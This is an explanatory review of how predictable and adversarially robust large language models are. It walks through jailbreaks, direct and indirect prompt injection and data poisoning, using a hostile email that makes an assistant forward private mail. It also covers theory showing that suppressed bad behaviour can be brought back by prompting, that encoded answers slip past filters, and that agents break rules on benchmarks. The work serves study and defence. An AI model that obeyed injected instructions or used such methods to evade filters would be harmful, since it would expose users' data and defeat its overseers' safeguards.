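# Predictability and Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models in Deployment

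## What predictability and robustness mean for a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Companies build these models into email programs, browsers and customer service, where they receive inputs that nobody tested beforehand. Predictability is how well someone can say in advance whether, where and how often a model will fail. Adversarial robustness is how well the model keeps working as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A model can have either property without much of the other, and a high average test score does not show that it has either.

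### How one model does many tasks

A neural network consists of numerical weights arranged in layers. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights whenever it predicts the next word wrongly. For example, the network learns that "years" is the most likely word to follow "four score and seven" (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). The resulting base model holds a great deal of information but is not very useful as a product, so developers fine-tune it, training it further for a task or style of behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two main forms of fine-tuning: supervised fine-tuning on chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises outputs according to human preferences or whether an answer is correct.

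The trained model produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Because each token affects the probabilities of those that follow, one different word near the start can lead to a different answer. The same prompt can therefore succeed once and fail the next time, even if nothing has changed.

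Instead of fine-tuning a model for a task, a user can describe the task in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model will often pick it up with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is why one model can translate, summarise and write code on request. Researchers have not settled how it works. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list it first among the open problems in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, and ask whether it is sophisticated pattern-matching or an optimisation process that the network has learned to run internally.

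Unlike ordinary software, a language model has no written rules for what to do with each input. Programmers make mistakes, but their programs mostly do the same thing each time under normal use. Training shapes a model's behaviour only approximately, and Rescorla points out that a new input can produce unexpected behaviour even when it closely resembles the training data.

### Four questions about an email assistant

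Suppose a company offers an email assistant built on an LLM. The assistant summarises messages, and it is also an agent, meaning that the model can act through tools, in this case to search the mailbox and send messages. The model only produces text, but when that text has the form of a tool request, a surrounding program carries the request out, so a wrong output can become a wrong action. On a large test set of ordinary messages, the assistant does the right thing 95% of the time. Then a stranger sends a hostile message, written to make the assistant forward private mail to the stranger's address when it summarises the message.

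The 95% figure measures average accuracy. Someone who receives 200 ordinary messages a day should expect about ten mistakes if the mail resembles the test set, but often it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests before release and worse in real conditions.

Consistency is different from accuracy, since two assistants that are both 95% accurate can behave quite differently. One might fail on every message in Portuguese, which makes up 5% of the mail, and handle everything else correctly. The other might have a 5% chance of failing on any message, each time it runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Running the second assistant three times and taking the majority result would cut its error rate from 5%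 to about 0.7%, if the runs are independent and each is simply right or wrong. The same procedure would not help the first assistant, because it fails on Portuguese messages every time.

How well people can foresee the failures depends on what they know about the assistant. Once its owner has noticed the trouble with Portuguese, a person can take over those messages. Until then, the failures are a surprise even though they are regular. The model's stated confidence may also warn of failures. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because an assistant that is right 95% of the time and gives every message 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its owner can't tell which messages to check. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well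 confidence tracks success. They borrow the concern from aviation and nuclear engineering, and argue that frequent failures of a known kind can be easier to tolerate than rare, unexpected ones.

The hostile message raises the question of adversarial robustness. The 95% has almost no bearing on it, because it is an average over mail that people wrote for ordinary reasons. If one phrasing in a million would make the assistant give away the contents of the mailbox, normal correspondents will almost never use it, so the average could still be excellent. An attacker has to find that phrasing only once to cause a disaster.

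The literature does not clearly separate these questions, especially when it uses the word "robustness." Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, define it to include typing errors, rewording, changes in the kind of data a model receives, and deliberate manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues use it for rewording, changed data formats and faulty tools, and explicitly exclude attacks, so a good robustness score in their sense is not evidence that a model can withstand hostile messages. Accuracy scores also ignore severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, whereas an accuracy score counts a clumsy summary and a leaked mailbox as one error each.

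Accidents and attacks can also be hard to tell apart in real use. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Rescorla remarks that this gives users a reason to try again with a more insistent prompt. An honest user who does so is looking for an input that gets past the model's restrictions, much as an attacker would.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. Four kinds of attack matter most for LLMs.

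| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | The user | The user's own prompts | Often outsiders, such as the targets of a fraud |
| Direct prompt injection: sets the attacker's instructions above those of the application | The user | The user's own prompts | Often the company that runs the application |
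| Indirect prompt injection: plants instructions in material that the model will process | A third party | A web page, email, file or tool result | Usually the user |
| Data poisoning: corrupts what the model learns | Anyone who can add or alter training data | Part of the training data | Later users of the model, or people affected by its output |

The email assistant could face all four attacks. Its own user might jailbreak it to write fraudulent mail, or use direct injection to extract the confidential instructions that the company gave it. The stranger's message is an indirect injection, which harms a user who has done nothing wrong. Poisoning would have happened long before, for instance when a developer collected web pages that someone had planted for that purpose. A poisoned assistant might behave normally until a certain phrase appeared in a message, and tests on ordinary mail would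 probably miss that. Rescorla cites an experiment in which only 250 planted examples were enough to poison a model.

Prompt injection follows from the way a model generates text. The user's request and an outsider's message reach the network as one stream of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but the network processes the markers as more tokens, and nothing in its design forces it to treat one part as instructions and the other as data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the model to a "confusable deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick into using them for the outsider. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". SQL injection is a comparable, older attack in which a database runs an outsider's data as a command. Engineers can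 prevent it by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but an LLM has no such separation to enforce.

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. An attacker with the full weights, which anyone can download for an open model, can calculate how a small change to the input will shift the output and use the result to choose the next change. NIST calls attacks made with full knowledge of the system white-box attacks. Some services return probabilities with their answers, and an attacker who has these but not the weights must estimate the effect of a change by trying variants of the input. An attacker who sees only the final answers must judge each variant from those. Less access slows the search but does not rule it out. NIST reports that attacks on simpler classification models typically need fewer than a thousand queries, even without knowledge of the model's internals,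 and that attacks developed on one model often transfer to another, so an attacker can practice on an open model before targeting a closed one.

The sender of the hostile email may see even less, since the assistant's output goes to the victim, but the sender can open an account with the same service and practise there. An adaptive attacker has the further advantage of knowing which defence is in place, and changes the attack to suit it. A defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of it offers little protection.

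### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually summarise attack tests with an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is generally the share of the attacker's goals that testers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, as the name suggests. Testers may have allowed one attempt per goal or several hundred.

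The difference is large. Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose the hostile message has a 1% chance of working each time the stranger sends it. The chance that it works at least once is under 10% after 10 attempts, about 63% after 100 (1 − 0.99^100), and about 95% after 300. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in November 2025 that a 1% success rate against its browser agent "still represents meaningful risk".

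Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons that do not account for this arithmetic. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. But it sampled one answer per request for the rival and 392 for its own method, which needed only one of them to succeed. At *p* = 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of success. Chouldechova's team then repeated each harmful request 50 times, unaltered and at a high temperature, on an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported elsewhere for the best specialised method, although the two tests used somewhat different judges. This is a good reason to check how much of any sophisticated attack's success comes from repetition alone.

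The formula needs care when a test covers many targets. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of compromising a mailbox in one half of a group, while the other half are immune. The average chance per attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each mailbox only about 43% have been compromised, because the immune half never are. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found a less extreme version of this pattern in real jailbreaking data. For any one request, the chance of at least one success approached 100% exponentially fast as attempts were repeated, as the formula implies. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a single attempt almost never worked on a small share of them.

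Published success rates for prompt injection do not fit one fixed probability per attempt either. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release) that, without safeguards, attacks on one type of agent succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would have been enough to reach 98%. The single-attempt rate is thus a poor guide to the rate within 200 attempts, and vice versa. Such rates also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.0% within 15 attempts for the later Claude Opus 5, though in a different test.

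*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead proposes treating a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed. Under the same assumptions, the probability of this is *p*^*k*. An attack that works nine times in ten is nearly certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The stricter count measures how dependable an attack is, though a single success is enough to harm the owner of the mailbox.

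A judge must also decide what counts as a successful attack, and the judge is often another model. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rates still average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

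### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Anwar and colleagues use "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Mathematical theory can prove what holds for every model that meets certain assumptions, including whether good performance on ordinary inputs gives any protection against inputs chosen by an attacker. Repeating and rewording a task measures consistency directly, and experiments on fine-tuning and in-context examples can show whether a change made for one purpose alters behaviour elsewhere. An attack test shows only whether a particular attacker with a particular budget got through. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker gave up too early.

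Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of practical size, and forecasts of them from a small sample may not be reliable. Records of deployed systems show failures involving real users and real attackers, but only those that someone noticed and reported. Studying a model's internal workings might explain why a failure happens. It might also reveal a failure that no test has yet triggered, such as the email assistant's response to a phrase that someone planted in its training data.

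## Theoretical arguments that good generalisation does not bring robustness

A model generalises well if it performs well on new inputs of the same kind as its training data. Theorists have given several arguments that this provides little protection against a person who chooses the input. Each argument rests on assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

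Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Write *L*(*x*) for the loss on an input *x*. Ordinary training tries to make the average of *L*(*x*) small over the inputs that people normally supply. If an attacker can alter each input by some change *δ* from a set Δ of possible changes, a different quantity matters:

average over *x* of [ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*x* + *δ*) ].

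Worst-case loss is the average loss after an attacker has replaced each input with the version that maximises the model's loss, so it can be very large even when the model's ordinary loss is very small.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which good generalisation does not bring robustness. A classifier must guess a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. If there are 100 weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.3 times the label, the sign of any one of them matches the label only about 62% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

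If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.6 against the label, the average lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and a classifier that relies on it is right about 0.1% of the time. Each shift is smaller than the feature's normal random variation. With 10,000 weak features whose means are 0.03 times the label, shifts of only 0.06 have the same effect.

Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs, however sophisticated, gets at most 19% of attacked inputs right. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label. The classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an input whose strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like one of those 5%, so the classifier usually follows the weak features again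 and gets the label wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove more generally that if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the classifier's ordinary error rate is *e*, its accuracy under attack is at most *e* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the task itself. Changing the training objective does help, since a classifier trained to minimise the worst-case loss instead relies on the strong feature alone and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. The example also suggests why attacks often transfer between models. Two classifiers trained on separate samples of the same data will both rely on the weak features, so the same shifts fool both.

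Image classifiers show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 of them, and its fitted curve implies that raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the pixel change an attack needs by about two thirds. The theorem covers only a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. People seem to be both on many real tasks, though Tsipras and colleagues reply that a model may still learn brittle features when better ones exist. They also found that worst-case training improved ordinary accuracy when data were scarce.

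Δ is also harder to define for language than for images. For an image, Δ might contain every change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount. In a sentence, changing one word can reverse the meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of LLM theory, notes that robustness in language models sometimes lacks a simple mathematical definition.

*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to language models by studying small transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, that learn a linear relationship from worked examples in the prompt. The simplest version predicts with a weighted sum over the examples, where each example counts in proportion to its label. An attacker who controls one label can make it large enough to outweigh all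 the others. The team proved that changing a single example can force any output the attacker wants. The method generalises well from unaltered examples but has no step that discards outliers. More realistic transformers were vulnerable too. Training on attacked prompts made them much more robust, even when an attacker changed more examples than the training had covered.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports another encouraging result, based on a simplified transformer and tests on real LLMs. Developers can defend against a hostile string of length *M* at the end of a prompt by training on strings whose length is proportional to only √*M*. If the attack string is 100 times longer, the training strings need to be only ten times longer.

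### Behaviour that training suppresses without removing

Fine-tuning usually makes unwanted behaviour rarer without deleting it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that some prompt can then bring it back. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

*P* = *α P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊,

where *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of *P*₋ before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule:

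weight of *P*₋ / weight of *P*₊ = *α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(prompt)/*P*₊(prompt).

Suppose *α* is one in a million, and an attacker writes sentences that are each 100 times more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊. After three sentences the components have equal weight. After five, *P*₋ outweighs *P*₊ by 10,000 to 1, and the model behaves almost exactly as *P*₋ would.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The components must stay distinguishable, so that however long a text from *P*₋ grows, each new sentence favours *P*₋ by a factor whose logarithm averages more than some fixed *β*. And *P*₋ must behave badly after every prompt. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and require that the expected score of *P*₋ never exceed some negative number *γ*. They then prove that for any *α* and *ε* above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's expected score below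 *γ* + *ε*. A prompt of

(1/*β*) × (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences is long enough.

Because *α* enters the formula only through its logarithm, making the behaviour rarer gives limited protection. Based on experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log 1/*α* and 5 to 20 for *β*. With *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. If the ill-behaved component were a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need at most 1.4 more sentences.

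Some common defences also force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they do not rule out the attack. If the developer places a fixed text before the user's prompt to encourage good behaviour, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies favour *P*₊, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh them. Sampling *n* answers and keeping the best one adds only (log *n*)/*β* sentences to the prompt the attacker needs.

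Nobody can extract a true *P*₋ from a model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and used it as a substitute. Text sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly within a few sentences, close to the three that their fitted values predicted. They also estimated that *β* was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

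Anyone can write a distribution as a mixture of some kind, so the theorem depends on the stronger assumption that one component is persistently bad and distinguishable. Experiments that use a substitute for this component do not show that it exists. The prompt in the proof also consists of text typical of bad behaviour, which a filter might recognise.

Later work keeps the Bayesian account but has the evidence build up more slowly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how examples in a prompt move an LLM from one persona to another, with each further example adding less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which examines how LLMs infer the structure of a graph from a prompt, uses a similar assumption to calculate the number of observations at which the model tips from one hypothesis to another:

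*N** = (*b*/*g*)^(1/(1 − *r*)).

Here *b* is the initial log-odds against the new hypothesis, *g* is the strength of the evidence, and *r*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. Doubling *b* doubles the length needed when *r* is near 0, which resembles Wolf's steady accumulation, and quadruples it when *r* = 0.5. If harmful behaviour follows the same rule, making it initially less likely gives more protection than it would under Wolf's formula, although a long enough prompt would still elicit it.

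For narrow applications, there is also a guarantee that holds against every prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, pair a general model *L* with a small guide model *G*, trained only on text from one domain, such as medical questions. The general model proposes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The system accepts it only if *L*(*y*|*x*) is at most 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*), where *N* is the number of tokens in the answer and *k* sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then declines to answer. Whatever the prompt, the chance that the system gives the answer *y* is at most

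*T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*).

The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker cannot influence *G*(*y*). Suppose someone tries to get a ten-token answer about tax fraud from a health chatbot. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,000, the test allows a factor of 10 per token, and the system tries once, then no prompt can raise the answer's probability above 10^10 × 10^−30, or 10^−20. The probability is still non-zero, but that alone does not let an attacker make the answer likely.

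The guarantee covers each forbidden answer separately. There are far too many forbidden answers to add up their bounds, so an attacker might still obtain the same content in another wording. The guide also ignores any context in the prompt, and a stricter test can reject more legitimate answers. A general assistant has no narrow domain, so it would gain much less from this method than a health chatbot would.

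### Filters that judge text by its meaning

Many developers add a separate filter that checks prompts or answers. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such filter can be complete if it judges text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. LLMs can write programs, so no filter can correctly sort all their output into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem technically applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is also hard in practice.

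Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument that holds for texts of limited length. A model that follows instructions well enough can encode its answer, and an encoded harmful answer is just as harmful if the reader can decode it. If the filter has access only to the answer and has no information about which codes the user knows, any innocent-looking text might be a forbidden one in code, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything. A filter that also checks the prompt may find the request for encoding, and they accept that their strict result does not apply in that case.

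A filter that judged every text correctly could still fail, because a user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. The threat is limited because the user must already know how the pieces fit together. For example, a model that outputs single letters on request does not help a user who does not know what to spell.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to study filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. They construct a model that recovers such a puzzle from an ordinary-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instruction inside. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish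 this prompt from an innocent one. A related theorem covers output filters, including some that use more computation than the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, but their theorem on prompts proves only that some models defeat all such filters. They acknowledge that the behaviour of the model they construct may be contrived, and reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have repeatedly turned into real attacks, citing the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that no safeguard can withstand every adversarial prompt. Its argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a formal system cannot prove.

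Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in practice. They placed filters around a range of recent models and gave the filters more and more queries. For every model and every type of filter, the measured rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. They take this as evidence that filters cannot push the rate below some floor. But they identified harm by keywords, which can also appear in harmless answers, so some of the remaining rate may be harmless answers counted as harmful.

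### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives a user's request and a stranger's text as one stream of tokens. *ASIDE* (2025) traces prompt injection to the first processing step, which converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A word has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so the embedding doesn't show the word's role. The model has to infer the role from the surrounding text, which it learns to do from training examples.

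Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, derives a limit on how well any such inference can work. Trusted and untrusted text each produce some distribution of internal representations. Let *V* be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. When both sources are equally common, even the best possible guess about where a text came from is wrong at a rate of

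(1 − *V*)/2.

The error rate is 1% at *V* = 0.98. This is an average over ordinary text, just as the accuracy of Tsipras's classifier is an average over ordinary inputs. An attacker would try to write text that falls in the overlap, where the error rate can be far higher.

The limit disappears if the distributions do not overlap, and a developer can try to separate them. *ASIDE* proposes rotating the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, which marks them as data from the start. But even when the embeddings identify a text's origin perfectly, the model can still follow instructions in it, because training determines how the later layers use that information.

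Sometimes the model should follow instructions contained in data. If the owner of an email assistant asks it to do whatever a colleague's message requests, the message is both data and instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating data from instructions as an open research problem and describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It argues that training can make prompt injection rarer but cannot guarantee that untrusted text will never authorise an action. That guarantee would also require a record, kept outside the token stream, of where each piece of text came from, which an attacker cannot forge. A program around the model could use this record to enforce the separation between trusted and untrusted text.

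### Failures that follow from next-word prediction

LLMs can fail even when no one is attacking them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predict where these failures will occur from LLMs' main training task, which is predicting the next word of internet text (autoregression). They expect a model to do worse on tasks that are rare in its training data, on questions whose correct answer is an improbable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, on improbable inputs.

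The prediction about answers is surprising for a task such as decoding a message, where only one answer is right and its probability as a piece of English should not matter. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

If the model had learned the task perfectly, *P*(input | output) would be zero for every wrong answer. In practice its estimates are imperfect, so several answers remain possible, and those that are more common as text have an advantage.

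McCoy and colleagues tested these predictions with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A person who can undo shifts of one and three can presumably undo a shift of two. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages correctly with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Shifts of one, three and thirteen are the most common in internet text, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on all the others.

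GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the content of the message. With a shift of thirteen, it was 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when the answer was an improbable string of words. Its mistakes could be fluent. For example, with a shift of twelve, GPT-4 decoded a message that meant "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", although it decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of thirteen.

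In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason in steps before it answers. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a gap reappeared when they made two of the tasks harder. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

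GPT-4 and o1 are old models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The prediction is only that improbable cases are harder than probable ones, so a newer model that decodes every shift would not refute it. A tester can use the prediction to decide where to look for failures. If a model handles a familiar task well, the tester should try an unusual version of that task before trusting the model.

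### Rates and costs of failure

None of these arguments gives the failure rate of a particular model. A proof that some harmful text will always get past a filter applies both to a filter that misses one harmful text in ten and to one that misses one in a trillion. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a limit that holds for every training algorithm, given a base model and a reward, but the limit does not describe how a model responds to the worst prompt.

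Wolf and colleagues give a formula for prompt length, but the result depends heavily on *β*. With log 1/*α* at 18 and *ε* at 0.1, the formula gives about four sentences if *β* is 5 and about 2,200 if *β* is 0.01. Nobody can read these values off a released model. The length of a prompt also does not determine how much work it takes to find or how much harm it does. The owner of an email assistant has good reason to suspect that some hostile message would work, but can learn only by measurement whether a stranger is likely to need ten attempts or ten million to find one.

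## Experiments that repeat and reword the same task

Most benchmarks run each task once, in one wording, and report the share of tasks solved. Readers cannot tell from this score whether the model would solve the same task again, or would solve it if the user had worded it differently. Several groups have tested this directly, without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran the most detailed test of agents, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

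### The Princeton experiments

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

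Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five casual rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, the team changed the format of data and tools (for example, 14:00 became 2:00 PM) or made some tool calls fail. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

| Dimension | Question | What the team measured |
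|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task turn out alike? | Success or failure, the actions and their order, and the cost |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | Accuracy with new wording, new formats or failing tools, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its success? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
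| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | The share of tasks without violations, and the severity of the violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% could still get a high average.

### Measures of consistency and confidence

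If an agent solves a task on a share *p* of its runs, the task's outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed.

A task that the agent solves on 80% of runs therefore scores 0.6², or 0.36. If the runs are independent, the agent has a 99.97% chance (1 − 0.2^5) of succeeding at least once in five runs, which is the figure that matters to a programmer who can rerun it until the code passes a test. An airline whose customers make the same request every day and expect the same treatment would care about the chance of succeeding on all five runs, which is only 33% (0.8^5).

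An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solves 66.5% has a consistency of 0.69. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of consistency. If a task's true success rate is 80%, its consistency score should be 0.36, but the average over many five-run experiments is about 0.49 because all five runs often succeed by luck.

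An earlier version of the formula had a larger error. It overestimated the variation between runs, so any task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome scored zero. Outside readers noticed the mistake and the team corrected it. The team had first reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, but the corrected scores on the dashboard range from 0.55 to 0.87.

To measure calibration, the team sorts an agent's results into groups by stated confidence. For each group *b*, let *n*_*b* be the number of results, *c*_*b* their average confidence and *y*_*b* the share that were correct. With *N* results in all, the calibration score is

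1 − sum over *b* of (*n*_*b*/*N*) × |*y*_*b* − *c*_*b*|.

Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent had more confidence in the success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines both properties in one number:

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence in a result and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score leaves out the subtraction from 1, so that lower is better.)

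Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time. The first always states 70% confidence, so its calibration is a perfect 1. The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. Its calibration is lower, at 0.875, but its discrimination is perfect, so an owner who checks everything it rates below 50% will catch every mistake. The second agent has the better Brier score, 0.97 against 0.79. The study uses the Brier score alone as its overall measure of predictability.

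### Small gains over two years of releases

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The overall score combines predictability, consistency and robustness, which have very different ranges across the 15 agents on the dashboard. Predictability runs from 0.43 to 0.84, consistency from 0.69 to 0.84 and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and most agents are already close to its maximum, so the overall score would rise slowly even if the other two measures improved quickly.

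Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but has stayed flat or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard solves 80.0% of tasks, but its discrimination score is 0.54, so its stated confidence barely helps users decide which results to check.

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. The same agent's outcome consistency is 0.85, the score it would get if one run in five differed from the others on almost a quarter of tasks and all five agreed on the rest. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve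 a task, but they did not test this explanation separately.

Rewording the instructions lowered accuracy more than technical faults did. The dashboard's scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the wording changed. The newest models did modestly better. Accuracy fell more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads a GAIA research question can start a completely different search, while the airline agent in τ-bench has few valid actions to choose from.

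Most agents coped well with failing tools, but the test was mild. The team injected a fault into 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. At those rates, only about 2% of all tool calls would end in an error that the agent has to deal with (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model used as a judge has its own reliability problems.

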